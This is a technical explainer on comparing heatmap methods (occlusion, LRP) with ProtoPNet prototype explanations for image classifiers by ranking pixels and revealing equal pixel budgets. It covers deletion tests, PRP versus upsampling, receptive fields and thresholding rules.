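# Comparing heatmaps and prototype-based explanations at equal pixel budgets

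## What heatmaps and prototype explanations show

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a class such as "school bus" or "bald eagle". It doesn't return a reason, so researchers have built many methods to explain its output. Most of these methods produce a heatmap (also called a relevance map, saliency map or attribution map), which scores every pixel by its importance to the output. A smaller group uses prototypes. These methods mark part of the image and show it next to a patch of a training photograph that the network rates as similar. Comparing the two kinds of explanation requires a common measure, and one candidate is the number of pixels shown. Researchers can rank the pixels according to each explanation, uncover the same number from the top of each ranking, and test whether a person or a model can still recognise the picture.

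*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people could recognise objects from the pixels each method selected, but the numbers of pixels were not equal. ProtoPNet, the prototype method, could uncover up to a sixth of each image, while the two heatmap methods, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), were guaranteed only a tenth. Participants recognised the object in 88% of cases with ProtoPNet, 84% with LRP and 75% with occlusion. People are more likely to recognise a picture when they see more of it, so these percentages alone cannot separate the quality of ProtoPNet's pixel choices from the effect of its larger allowance.

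### Two ways to make a heatmap

Occlusion is the simpler method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct class. One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the network's top answer became "tennis ball". As a formula, the score for a patch position $u$ is

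$$R(u) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus u}),$$

where $f(x)$ is the class score for the intact image $x$ and $f(x_{\setminus u})$ the score for the same image with the patch at $u$ covered. A large positive value marks evidence for the class. A negative value means that the score rose once the region disappeared, so the region probably favoured some other class.

The map depends on the size of the patch, which the experimenter has to choose. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper about another heatmap method, compares patches from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and recommends 35 by 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Dawoud and colleagues used a black patch 32 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. This gives 25 positions along each side of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so a single explanation requires 625 runs of the classifier. But occlusion needs no access to the network's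 internals.

Occlusion has two other weaknesses. Black squares are unusual in photographs, so part of the drop in score may come from the square itself rather than from what it hides. Occlusion also covers only one region at a time. If the network can recognise a car from either of two wheels, covering one hardly lowers the score, so both wheels look unimportant.

LRP gets its map from a single backward pass through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score, treat it as a quantity of "relevance", and divide it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it arrives at the pixels. The basic rule is

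$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}}\, R_k, \qquad \text{with } c_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}.$$

Here $j$ is a neuron in the lower layer and $k$ is a neuron in the layer above it. The activation (output) of $j$ is $a_j$, and the weight of the connection from $j$ to $k$ is $w_{jk}$. Their product $c_{jk}$ is the contribution of $j$ to the input of $k$, and $R_k$ is the relevance already assigned to $k$. The denominator sums the contributions of every neuron $i$ that feeds $k$, plus the bias, a constant treated as one more input with activation 1. The fraction is therefore the share of $j$ in the total input of $k$. The outer sum adds up the relevance that $j$ receives from every neuron it feeds.

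Suppose neuron $k$ has a relevance of 10 and three lower neurons contributed 3, 2 and −1 to its input, 4 in total. They receive relevance in proportion to these contributions, so 7.5, 5 and −2.5, which add up to 10. The method is defined by this conservation, in which all the relevance that flows into a neuron flows out again. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, likens it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. Conservation is exact only without bias terms, because a bias absorbs some of the relevance. After the last step, the relevances of all pixels add up to $f(x)$, and a pixel with negative relevance counts as evidence against the class.

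Now let the three contributions be 3, 2 and −4.9. Their total is 0.1, and the same rule hands out 300, 200 and −490. The sum is still 10, but a map full of such numbers is useless. Practitioners therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which gives up exact conservation, or use rules that favour positive contributions, and they often apply different rules in different layers. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Two teams can both report "LRP" for the same network and the same photograph and have different maps, so a comparison ought to name its rules. (The Berlin study used a combination known as "Epsilon Plus Flat".)

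Occlusion and LRP also differ in detail and speed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes occlusion maps made with 32-by-32-pixel patches as coarse but good for indicating regions, whereas LRP preserves fine structure. In the review's tests on VGG-16, a standard image network, occlusion produced 2.4 explanations per second and LRP produced 204.1.

The scores are not comparable, since one method records drops in a class score and the other divides that score among the pixels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by treating a heatmap as an ordered collection of pixels. Sorting the pixels by score and keeping only their order gives a pixel ranking, which is the order, from most to least important, in which an experiment reveals or removes an explanation's pixels. The ranking discards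 the size of the differences between scores, so a pixel with fifty times the relevance of the next one is only one place ahead of it.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a class

Occlusion and LRP explain an already trained network. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a new one, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which compares images with prototypes as part of classifying them. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) lists the network's three blocks as a convolutional network (which scans the image with small filters), a prototype layer, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores.

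The convolutional block turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector of $D$ numbers that encodes what the network has detected around that place; $D$ is 128, 256 or 512. A prototype is a stored vector of the same length. For every prototype $p_j$ and every cell vector $z$, the prototype layer computes the squared distance $\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$ and converts it into a similarity score:

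$$s_j(z) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small positive constant. When the two vectors lie far apart the fraction is close to 1 and the score close to 0. When they coincide the score reaches its maximum, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ as an illustration: the maximum is then about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. The score rewards near-identity and is almost flat everywhere else.

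The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map, which some papers call an activation map. When the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph by interpolation (upsampling), it looks much like a coarse heatmap, with one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels. The network uses only the largest of the 49 scores for classification, so a prototype that matches in one place counts as much as one that matches equally well in six.

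Each prototype thus supplies one number, and the fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers as the score for each class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a prototypical head of that species, and 4.392 between its wing and a prototypical wing. Both count towards the score for "red-bellied woodpecker". The weight between a prototype and its own class starts at 1, and the weight to every other class starts at −0.5. A late stage of training pushes those negative weights towards zero, to stop the network from classifying a bird as one species because it doesn't resemble another.

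None of this requires the prototypes to correspond to a picture, and during the first stage of training they don't. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector that the network computes from any training image of the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to one place in one photograph, which can be displayed. Moving the prototypes can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if, among other conditions, the moves are small and the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

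ProtoPNet is a different classifier from the ordinary network it is built on. On cropped bird images, its ResNet-34 version had an accuracy of 79.2%, against 82.3% for ResNet-34 without prototypes. With VGG-16, the prototype version was more accurate, at 76.1% against 74.6%. An LRP map of an ordinary network and a ProtoPNet explanation therefore concern the decisions of two models, even if the models share most of their architecture and give the same answer.

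The complete explanation is also a good deal larger than a heatmap. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, a framework for testing explanations on people, list what ProtoPNet displays for a single prediction on CUB:

- ten prototypes, the number that each species has
- the source images, that is, the training photographs from which the prototypes come
- heatmaps that show where the photograph matches each prototype
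- the similarity scores, which are continuous and have no common scale such as 0 to 1
- the weights by which the network multiplies those scores

The whole network holds 2,000 prototypes. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical detail and showed participants mainly the matches between prototypes and image regions. A pixel ranking removes much more of the explanation. It can preserve where a match lies, but not which training photograph the region resembles. Dawoud and colleagues, for instance, kept only the similarity map of the best-matching prototype.

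### Maps drawn by people

A recognition rate of 84% is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do with pixels that other people chose. Two online games provide such pixels. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Clicktionary, in which a teacher sees an image of 300 by 300 pixels and a student sees a blank. The teacher drags the mouse over the parts that should identify the object, and each "bubble" uncovers 18 by 18 pixels for the student, who types guesses until one is right. Once the teacher has started, new bubbles keep appearing under the cursor, each within the radius of the one before, so the teacher can't click on scattered parts of the image or pause to think between bubbles. The importance map of an image is the average number of bubbles at each pixel over all pairs of players.

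Players agreed closely with one another. Linsley and colleagues repeatedly split them at random into two groups and compared the groups' maps. The average rank correlation was 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another. The correlation between the human maps and LRP maps of VGG-16 was 0.33.

Pairing up live players does not scale, so the successor game, ClickMe, replaces the student with a neural network. In *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018), players had seven seconds per round to paint bubbles of 14 by 14 pixels over the most informative parts of an image, while the network tried to recognise the image from somewhat larger bubbles. The game produced 472,946 maps for 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image, so the map of any one image reflects the habits of only two or three people.

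Another experiment in the same paper is the reason to use ClickMe maps as a baseline. Images were flashed with only their most important pixels visible, and 120 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether they saw an animal. Those who saw the pixels ClickMe ranked highest reached their best performance with 40% of the ClickMe features visible, which was 6% of the image. A second group saw pixels in the order of a saliency map, which records what draws people's eyes when they look at a picture with no task in mind. This group reached its best performance only when the entire image was visible. So people can recognise things from the pixels that other people chose for recognition in ClickMe. If another explanation communicates equally well, people should perform about as well with the same number of its pixels.

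Participants in the Berlin study had to name one of 17 classes, which is harder than deciding whether an image shows an animal, so the 6% figure should not be applied to that study. They recognised 81% of the images with ClickMe maps, fewer than with LRP or ProtoPNet, so the ClickMe baseline is not an upper limit.

### Pixel budgets, and what a comparison is for

The pixel budget is the number of pixels, or the fraction of the image, that an explanation may reveal. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a tenth is about 5,018 pixels and a sixth is about 8,363. The difference would fill a square of 58 by 58 pixels, which is enough to show a bird's head in many photographs. Budgets are matched when every compared method reveals the same number of pixels of the same image. Equal averages over a whole collection are not enough, because one method might reveal 5% of the easy images and 15% of the hard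 ones while another does the reverse, and their averages could still agree.

Some studies compare heatmaps with prototypes while keeping the prototype explanation closer to its original form than a matched pixel budget allows. For each format, Kim and colleagues asked people to use the explanations to pick the correct one of four predictions. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed the same 24 participants mock-ups of heatmap, concept and prototype explanations. But the formats in such studies differ in many ways at once, including how much there is to look at. A matched budget holds one quantity fixed but requires leaving out the training photographs.

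The comparison can measure either how well an explanation informs a person or how well it reflects the model. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a heatmap covers the whole of a handwritten 3. Anyone who sees just those pixels reads a 3 at once, but the map is useless as an account of the classifier because it doesn't single out the strokes and gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. A heatmap can also reflect the model without informing a person. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a test on a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog. The testers removed the 10% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method based on the network's derivatives. The network's score collapsed, although the dog looked almost untouched.

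The same doubt applies to prototype explanations, even though the prototypes take part in the computation. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, found that the enlarged similarity maps of ProtoPNet and the related ProtoTree do not correctly locate the regions the similarity depends on. In one ProtoTree example, the displayed patches suggest that the model compared tree branches, but the bird also contributed to the match. One reason is that a grid cell may depend on the entire photograph, not just the square of pixels beneath it.

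ClickMe maps show why the two questions need separate tests. People painted these maps without using the classifier that the Berlin study set out to explain, so the maps contain no information about the classifier's decision. Participants still recognised four in five images from them. Recognition by people is therefore evidence about the first question only. Answering the second requires running the classifier itself on the altered images.

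## Turning a prototype explanation into a ranking of pixels

Sorting a heatmap's scores produces a pixel ranking. A ProtoPNet explanation takes more work to rank because the network computes 2,000 coarse similarity maps for one bird photograph, and none of them scores individual pixels. Revealing "the top 10%" of such an explanation requires first choosing which prototypes to include, deciding which regions count as shown, and converting the maps' cells into pixels. Published studies differ on all of these choices, so the rankings can differ a good deal.

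### Which prototypes count

The easiest rule is to keep only the best-matching prototype, as Dawoud and colleagues did, because that leaves only one map, so nothing has to be combined. But the class score is a weighted sum over all the prototypes, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, points out. In the woodpecker photograph from Chen and colleagues, the wing's similarity score was about two thirds of the head's. If the two weights are equal, the wing added about two thirds as much to the class score as the head did, but a best-match ranking ignores it.

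"Best match" is also ambiguous. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) picked the most strongly activated prototype of any class. That suited their purpose of testing the maps themselves, but it could fail to explain the predicted class, since that prototype may belong to a species the network rejected.

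A broader rule includes all the prototypes of the predicted class, and so includes the wing. Xu-Darme and colleagues did something close to this, taking from each test image the ten patches most similar to any prototype of that class. But if every prototype receives the same area, one with a match score of 0.5 gets as many pixels as one with a score of 6.5.

A weighted sum avoids that. For class $c$ and grid cell $v$ it is

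$$M_c(v) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j(v),$$

where $s_j(v)$ is the similarity between cell $v$ and prototype $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is the weight of that prototype for the class. One network computes exactly this map. Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues (2025), in *CountXplain*, built a prototype network that counts cells in microscope images. It adds up whole similarity maps, with learned weights, and the sum over all positions is the count.

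In ProtoPNet only the peak of each map counts, as the survey *This looks like what?* (2025) also notes, so summing whole maps would bring in 48 values per prototype that had no effect on the class score. A version that respects the network's arithmetic puts each prototype's contribution in its winning cell $v_j^*$ and nowhere else:

$$M_c(v) = \sum_{j:\; v_j^* = v} w_{cj}\, s_j(v_j^*).$$

The values in this map's 49 cells add up to the class score. The map can also reverse the order of a best-match ranking. Suppose one prototype matches the head with a score of 6.5, and three prototypes match the same wing cell with scores of 4.4, 2.0 and 1.5, all with weight 1. The best-match rule ranks the head first, but summing ranks the wing first because its scores total 7.9.

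Several prototypes sometimes highlight the same part of an image. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows the top four maps from several prototype networks. For one of them, EvalProtoPNet, at least two of the four maps highlighted the same part in each example. A ranking meant to reflect the model should count these repeated matches, even if they seem redundant, because the network itself adds them.

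The sum should in principle run over all 2,000 prototypes, including those of other species. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) counts 4,000 numbers in that complete explanation, one similarity and one weight per prototype. Including only the ten prototypes of the predicted class changes the sum little if training has pushed the other weights close to zero, which researchers can check by inspecting the weights. The same rule works for many later networks, because *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), which covers prototype networks with various similarity functions, gives them all a final linear layer with a weight for each prototype and class.

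### What counts as shown

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and 5% of that is about 2,509. If ten prototypes each mark 5% of the test image, together they cover half of it if no two regions overlap, but only 5% if all ten mark the same place.

The original display makes pixels harder to count because it gives each prototype its own panel. Ten panels show ten regions of 2,509 pixels each, which add up to 50% of the image's pixel count even if all ten show the same wing. Each region also appears next to a patch from a training photograph. If those patches are equally large, the total doubles to about 50,176 pixels, as many as the test image has. The same explanation could therefore have a size of 5% if repeated pixels are counted once, 50% if they are counted in every panel, or 100% if the training patches are also included.

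For a recognition test on a single, partly covered photograph, the right pixel count is the size of the regions' union, because uncovering a pixel twice shows nothing new. The sum over panels is a better measure of how much a person has to look at. Training patches come from other photographs, so they can't be included in the union or the ranking. They would also make the test too easy, because showing an intact head of the correct species beside the covered photograph nearly reveals the answer.

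If we take the union of ready-made 5% regions, the total area still depends on how much they overlap. Four regions cover 20% of the image when none overlap, but only 15% when two of them coincide. It is safer to combine the similarity maps first, rank the pixels of the combined map, and reveal them from the highest rank down until the pixel budget is reached.

### From 49 cells to 50,176 pixels

Each 32-by-32 grid cell contains 1,024 pixels, or 2.04% of the image. A 5% budget therefore covers about two and a half cells, and a budget of one sixth of the image covers about eight.

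Upsampling fills in values between the cell centres. If two neighbouring cells have similarities of 6 and 4, linear interpolation gives a pixel a quarter of the way from the first centre to the second a value of 5.5, which the network never computed. The order of pixels within a cell therefore comes from the interpolation formula, and only the order of the cells comes from the model. ProtoPNet uses cubic interpolation, which produces a smoother surface and a somewhat different order but adds no information. A recognition curve with steps finer than 2% would look precise but would mostly reflect the shape of the interpolated surface.

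The next step is to threshold the enlarged map. Xu-Darme and colleagues and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* report that ProtoPNet keeps the top 5% of the map, whereas Sacha and colleagues give the 90th percentile, which would keep 10%. The second threshold keeps twice as many pixels, so the phrase "the ProtoPNet visualisation" alone does not specify a study's pixel budget.

ProtoTree, which replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, sets every cell except the best one to zero and then enlarges the map. This is more accurate in one respect, since the other cells had no effect on the score, but it ranks pixels very poorly. The enlarged map is a single bump whose shape doesn't depend on the photograph, so any two photographs with the same winning cell have the same pixel ranking. With linear interpolation, the bump from a cell away from the edge covers 64 by 64 pixels, or 8.2%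 of the image. All other pixels tie at zero, so the rest of a 10% budget would have to be chosen at random.

Bounding boxes cause a separate problem because they can include many pixels ranked below the cutoff. ProtoPNet draws the smallest rectangle around its top 5% of pixels and displays the whole rectangle. Suppose the top 5% consists of two blobs of 35 by 36 pixels each, 2,520 pixels in all, at opposite corners of an area of 120 by 100. The rectangle around both contains 12,000 pixels, or 24% of the image, and almost four fifths of them are outside the top 5%.

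The extra pixels can also change what a prototype appears to show. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show a prototype whose map marks only background while its rectangle includes part of the object. They replaced the rectangle with an outline around all activations above 70%. The outline follows the map more closely, but its area still varies because the cutoff is a score, so it doesn't hold a pixel budget either. Mohammed and colleagues kept the top 1% of the map and drew a separate box around each connected region. In the example with two blobs, this would remove nearly all the extra pixels, although a box around a round region still includes corners outside the region. The simplest way to match budgets is to drop the boxes and reveal the top-ranked pixels directly.

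### Tracing a match back to the pixels

Upsampling uses only the similarity map, not the network that produced it. The alternatives start from the cell with the highest similarity and work backwards through the layers to find the pixels that produced the match.

One alternative is SmoothGrad times input. The gradient of the similarity score with respect to a pixel says how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Single gradients are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added, and the last step multiplies the average by the pixel's own value:

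$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x+\eta_k).$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $s$ is the similarity in the winning cell, and $\eta_k$ is the noise in copy $k$. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies, then averaged over the three colour channels, took absolute values and blurred the result slightly. Because of the absolute values, a pixel that weakened the match ranks as high as one that strengthened it by the same amount. If the LRP heatmap keeps its signs, the two rankings follow different rules.

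The other alternative adapts LRP to prototypes. *This looks More Like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) calls it Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). PRP treats one prototype's similarity score as the relevance to divide up.

1. The winning cell receives the whole score, and the other 48 cells receive nothing.
2. The cell divides its relevance among its $D$ channels, the separate numbers that make up its vector. Channels in which the image agrees closely with the prototype receive more. The share of channel $c$ is proportional to $1/(d_c+\varepsilon)$, where $d_c$ is the squared difference in that channel and $\varepsilon$ a small constant.
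3. From there, LRP rules carry the relevance down to the pixels, and in the convolutional layers they follow only positive contributions.

As an example of step 2, suppose a vector has three channels with squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20. The inverses are about 100, 25 and 5, so the channels receive roughly 77%, 19% and 4% of the relevance. The total squared distance is 0.25, which gives a similarity of about 1.61, so the closest channel passes on about 1.24.

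PRP and LRP both rank pixels using the same kind of backward pass, so a difference between their rankings is less likely to be an artefact of interpolation in one of them. PRP is slower than upsampling. Gautam and colleagues measured 0.71 seconds for one PRP pass and 0.001 seconds for upsampling. At that speed, running PRP for ten prototypes per image on a thousand images would take about two hours, which is practical for most studies.

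Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which they put a yellow square on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. The network recognised 100% of stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it, so it had clearly learned the square. In the upsampled maps, no prototype clearly focused on the square, and only prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to touch it. Removing those two reduced accuracy on stop signs with the square to 21.6%, but when they retrained the final layer on the remaining eight, accuracy rose to 88.8%. The other prototypes must also have responded to the square, which the upsampled maps had not shown.

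In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, PRP maps highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though weakly for some. One map marked both the square and the letters "ST" elsewhere on the sign. Enlarging a single cell can't mark two separate areas, because the bump is always one connected region.

### The test by Xu-Darme and colleagues

A planted square is an extreme case. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the three ways of finding pixels on ordinary photographs, using the 11,788 bird images in CUB and the 16,185 images of 196 car models in Stanford Cars. They trained ProtoPNet on bird photographs cropped to the bird, and ProtoTree on uncropped ones. They used ResNet50 as the convolutional part in most cases and VGG19 in one.

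Their deletion test works on one match at a time. It ranks the pixels, masks the top-ranked ones in steps of 0.1% of the image up to 2%, and recomputes the similarity at the original winning cell. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones the similarity depends on most, it falls quickly. The score is the area under the similarity curve, scaled so that 200 means masking had no effect. They stopped at 2% because heavily masked images no longer resemble anything the network was trained on, and its output can become erratic.

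Lower scores are better. In each pair below, the first number is for the prototypes in their training images and the second is for the matching patches in test images.

| Network and images | Upsampling | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 74 / 136 | 77 / 139 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 74 / 132 | 62 / 121 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 91 / 176 | 68 / 141 | 61 / 136 |
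| ProtoTree (ResNet50), birds | 196 / 190 | 181 / 164 | 153 / 130 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 192 / 181 | 175 / 168 | 150 / 142 |

Upsampling is worst in every row. For ProtoTree prototypes on birds, its score of 196 means that similarity stayed, on average, at 98% of its original value as the pixels it ranked most important were removed. The same calculation gives about 77% for PRP, which is better but still high. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the methods' scores are much closer together. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that this is due to cropping, because even a poor ranking is likely to select pixels that matter when the bird fills the frame.

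The 2% limit also puts upsampling at a disadvantage because it allows only 1,003 pixels, slightly fewer than one cell contains. The test therefore takes place almost entirely at a scale where interpolation alone determines the upsampled ranking. Upsampling might do better at 10% or 15% of the image, which is closer to the budgets in recognition studies, but this test can't show whether it would.

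The same paper also tests whether the marked pixels lie on the bird. It takes the top 2% of pixels and counts a prototype as off target if less than 5% of those pixels fall within the bird's outline. With upsampling, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes are off target, compared with 8.7% with SmoothGrad and 0.5%, a single prototype, with PRP. For patches in test images, the figures are 51.9%, 14.5% and 0.5%. A user who trusted upsampling, the standard display, would conclude that about a third of the model's prototypes had learned background such as branches and sky.

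The fact that PRP marks pixels on the bird doesn't prove that the network used those pixels, since a method that always marked the most bird-like object would also pass this test. The deletion scores are better evidence, and they agree with this result. The 35.4% figure doesn't represent prototype networks in general. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50 on cropped birds, upsampling put 2.0% of prototypes off target and PRP put 1.3% off target. With VGG19, the figures were 15.4% and 10%, so the choice of backbone made more difference than the choice of map in these tests.

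### Why the cell may not lie above its evidence

Upsampling relies on the score in the top left cell being about the top left of the photograph. Whether it is depends on the cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. Every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so the receptive field grows with depth. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that the average receptive field is 100% of the image in most networks used for prototype models. The smallest average is 70%, for VGG19.

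The paper also offers a thought experiment in which a network swaps the rows and columns of its grid just before the prototype layer. ProtoPNet takes the maximum over all cells regardless of position, so every class score would stay the same, but the upsampled map would highlight the wrong part of the image. Real networks don't do this, and convolution roughly preserves position. However, classification doesn't depend on the grid lining up with the image, so good accuracy isn't evidence that they line up.

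Sacha and colleagues tested the assumption that the displayed box contains all the evidence for a prototype's activation. They left the pixels inside the box alone and changed the pixels outside it in 40 small steps chosen to reduce the activation. If the assumption were true, these changes would not affect the activation. In one example the activation fell by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different part of the picture. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable to this attack of four prototype networks on every measure except the movement of the box.

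An attack of this kind shows that outside pixels can affect the match, but not that they did so in the untouched photograph. Similarly, a receptive field of 100% means that any pixel could affect the match, though its influence may be tiny. When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended their deletion test to 10% of the image, masking less than 2% in PRP order removed over 80% of the similarity for ProtoPNet prototypes with ResNet50. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, it took around 7%. In practice, the evidence for a match seems fairly compact, but it may not lie under the cell.

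*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* proposes a modified network, PixPNet, which cuts the convolutional part short so that each cell can depend only on a limited region. With VGG13, the average receptive field is 9.7% and accuracy on uncropped birds is 75.3%. With VGG16, these figures are 52.5% and 79.8%. PixPNet also computes each cell's receptive field exactly and assigns the cell's similarity to every pixel in it. Where receptive fields overlap, each pixel takes the highest value. The class score is a plain sum of ten similarities, so all ten have equal weight.

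This makes the location trustworthy, but it is not ideal for ranking pixels because all the pixels in the winning cell's receptive field receive the same top score. A receptive field that covers 9.7% of a 224 by 224 image contains about 4,860 pixels, so with a 2% budget, the choice among them would be arbitrary.

To compare the mappings, the paper starts from an image of random noise, adds the real pixels back in ranked order, and records how many it takes to restore the original similarity. On a shortened ResNet18, PixPNet's mapping needed 4.1% of the pixels, PRP 25.4% and upsampling 96.8%. On a shortened ResNet50, PixPNet's mapping needed 72.8%, upsampling 97.8% and PRP 100%. PRP therefore did worse than upsampling on the ResNet50, the reverse of what Xu-Darme and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks and different tests, since one adds pixels to noise and the other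 masks at most 2% of a real photograph. PRP is probably the better default for standard ProtoPNets, but a careful researcher would run a deletion test on their own network before relying on it.

Recent work has partly moved away from upsampling. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP for its visualisations, citing the results of Xu-Darme and colleagues, and notes that two later networks, ProtoPool and PIPNet, also used upsampling. Whether activation maps show what the model relied on is also a question for vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. In two example photographs in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, the strongest activations of a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone were mostly scattered across the background. Given the ProtoTree result, such maps are weak evidence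 that the model relied on the background.

### What happens to "looks like that"

A pixel ranking leaves out the prototype's training image, however carefully a study finds the pixels. For example, one wing cell might match a prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker and, almost as well, a prototype of another species. The two matches support different classes, yet both could produce the same ranking. A heatmap loses less when it is converted to a ranking because it doesn't include a training image.

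Showing only the selected pixels is fair if the claim is about which method selects the more recognisable pixels, because both kinds of explanation are then judged on the same task. It is unfair if the result is supposed to show how well people understand the model's reasons, because participants don't see the training patches that were meant to explain those reasons. The loss is probably greatest for classes that laypeople can't tell apart. A few barred feathers mean little to someone who doesn't know woodpeckers, but next to a training patch with the same bars they at least show what the network compared.

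Reducing a prototype explanation to a pixel ranking can also make it look better than it is. Davoodi and colleagues show a match in which the prototype and the corresponding region of the test image don't look alike to a person. This mismatch is obvious in the full display and counts against the explanation, but it is lost in a pixel ranking, where the explanation will score well if the region happens to contain the animal's face.

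## Setting the pixel budget and revealing the image to it

Once every explanation is a ranking of pixels, researchers have to decide where to cut the ranking. One option is a value threshold, which keeps pixels above a set score, such as 0.5 on a map scaled from 0 to 1. The number of pixels revealed can then vary from map to map, so matching budgets requires cutting at a fixed number of pixels.

### Why one threshold reveals different areas

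In an invented example, two maps of the same 224 by 224 photograph are both scaled from 0 to 1. One is spiky, as an LRP map might be, and exceeds 0.5 on 0.4% of the pixels, about 201. The other is smooth, like an enlarged similarity map from ProtoPNet, and exceeds 0.5 on 12% of them, about 6,021. With a threshold of 0.5, the smooth map reveals thirty times as much of the photograph as the spiky one.

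The scaling adds to the problem because the highest-scoring pixel sets the scale for the others. If the top score in the spiky map doubled and nothing else changed, every other scaled score would halve, and the area above 0.5 would shrink from 201 pixels to one.

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmap methods on brain scans and divided each map by its 99th-percentile score instead of its maximum, which keeps one extreme value from setting the scale. About 1% of every map then lies above 1, but the share above 0.5 still differs between maps.

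A percentile cut keeps the same number of pixels whether the map is spiky or smooth. Siegel and colleagues kept the top 1% for brain scans and the top 5% for photographs, where the background takes up less of the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) cut the 256-cell attention maps of medical AI models at the 90th percentile, which left about 26 cells.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) show in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* how much the area matters. They scored heatmaps on photographs of defective industrial products by the share of each map's positive score that fell in a box around the defect. RISE, a method that averages random masks weighted by the class score each one produces, had a share of 2.1%, hardly better than the 1.9% of a random map. When they kept only the top 0.1% of pixels, its share rose to 58.5%. RISE had ranked the defect high,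 but it also gave small positive scores to the rest of the image, which together made up most of the full map's total.

WaFR, Danese and colleagues' own method, had a result of 64.8% on the full map and 65.8% on the top 0.1% of pixels. The difference is small because WaFR gives positive scores only to the regions its search selects, which Danese and colleagues describe as a design decision. The full-map comparison therefore depended partly on where each method set its zero point. Keeping the same number of top-ranked pixels for each method removes most of that effect.

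A percentile threshold can still miss the pixel budget if many pixels have the same score. For a 10% budget, the threshold is the 90th percentile, which is zero if 94% of the map is zero and the rest is positive. Keeping scores at or above zero then reveals the entire image, while keeping only scores above zero reveals 6%. It is safer to rank the pixels by score and reveal the top 10%.

### The procedure

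For an image with $N$ pixels and a budget fraction $b$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Bring every method's map to the same image size and rank its pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Break ties by a rule chosen in advance and used for every method.
3. Set $B = bN$, rounded to the nearest whole pixel.
4. Reveal the pixels ranked 1 to $B$ and cover all the others with the same filler, such as grey.
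5. Raise $b$ to the next value in a series chosen in advance, and repeat from step 3.

Each picture contains all the pixels of the one before it, because the ranking stays the same and only the cut moves.

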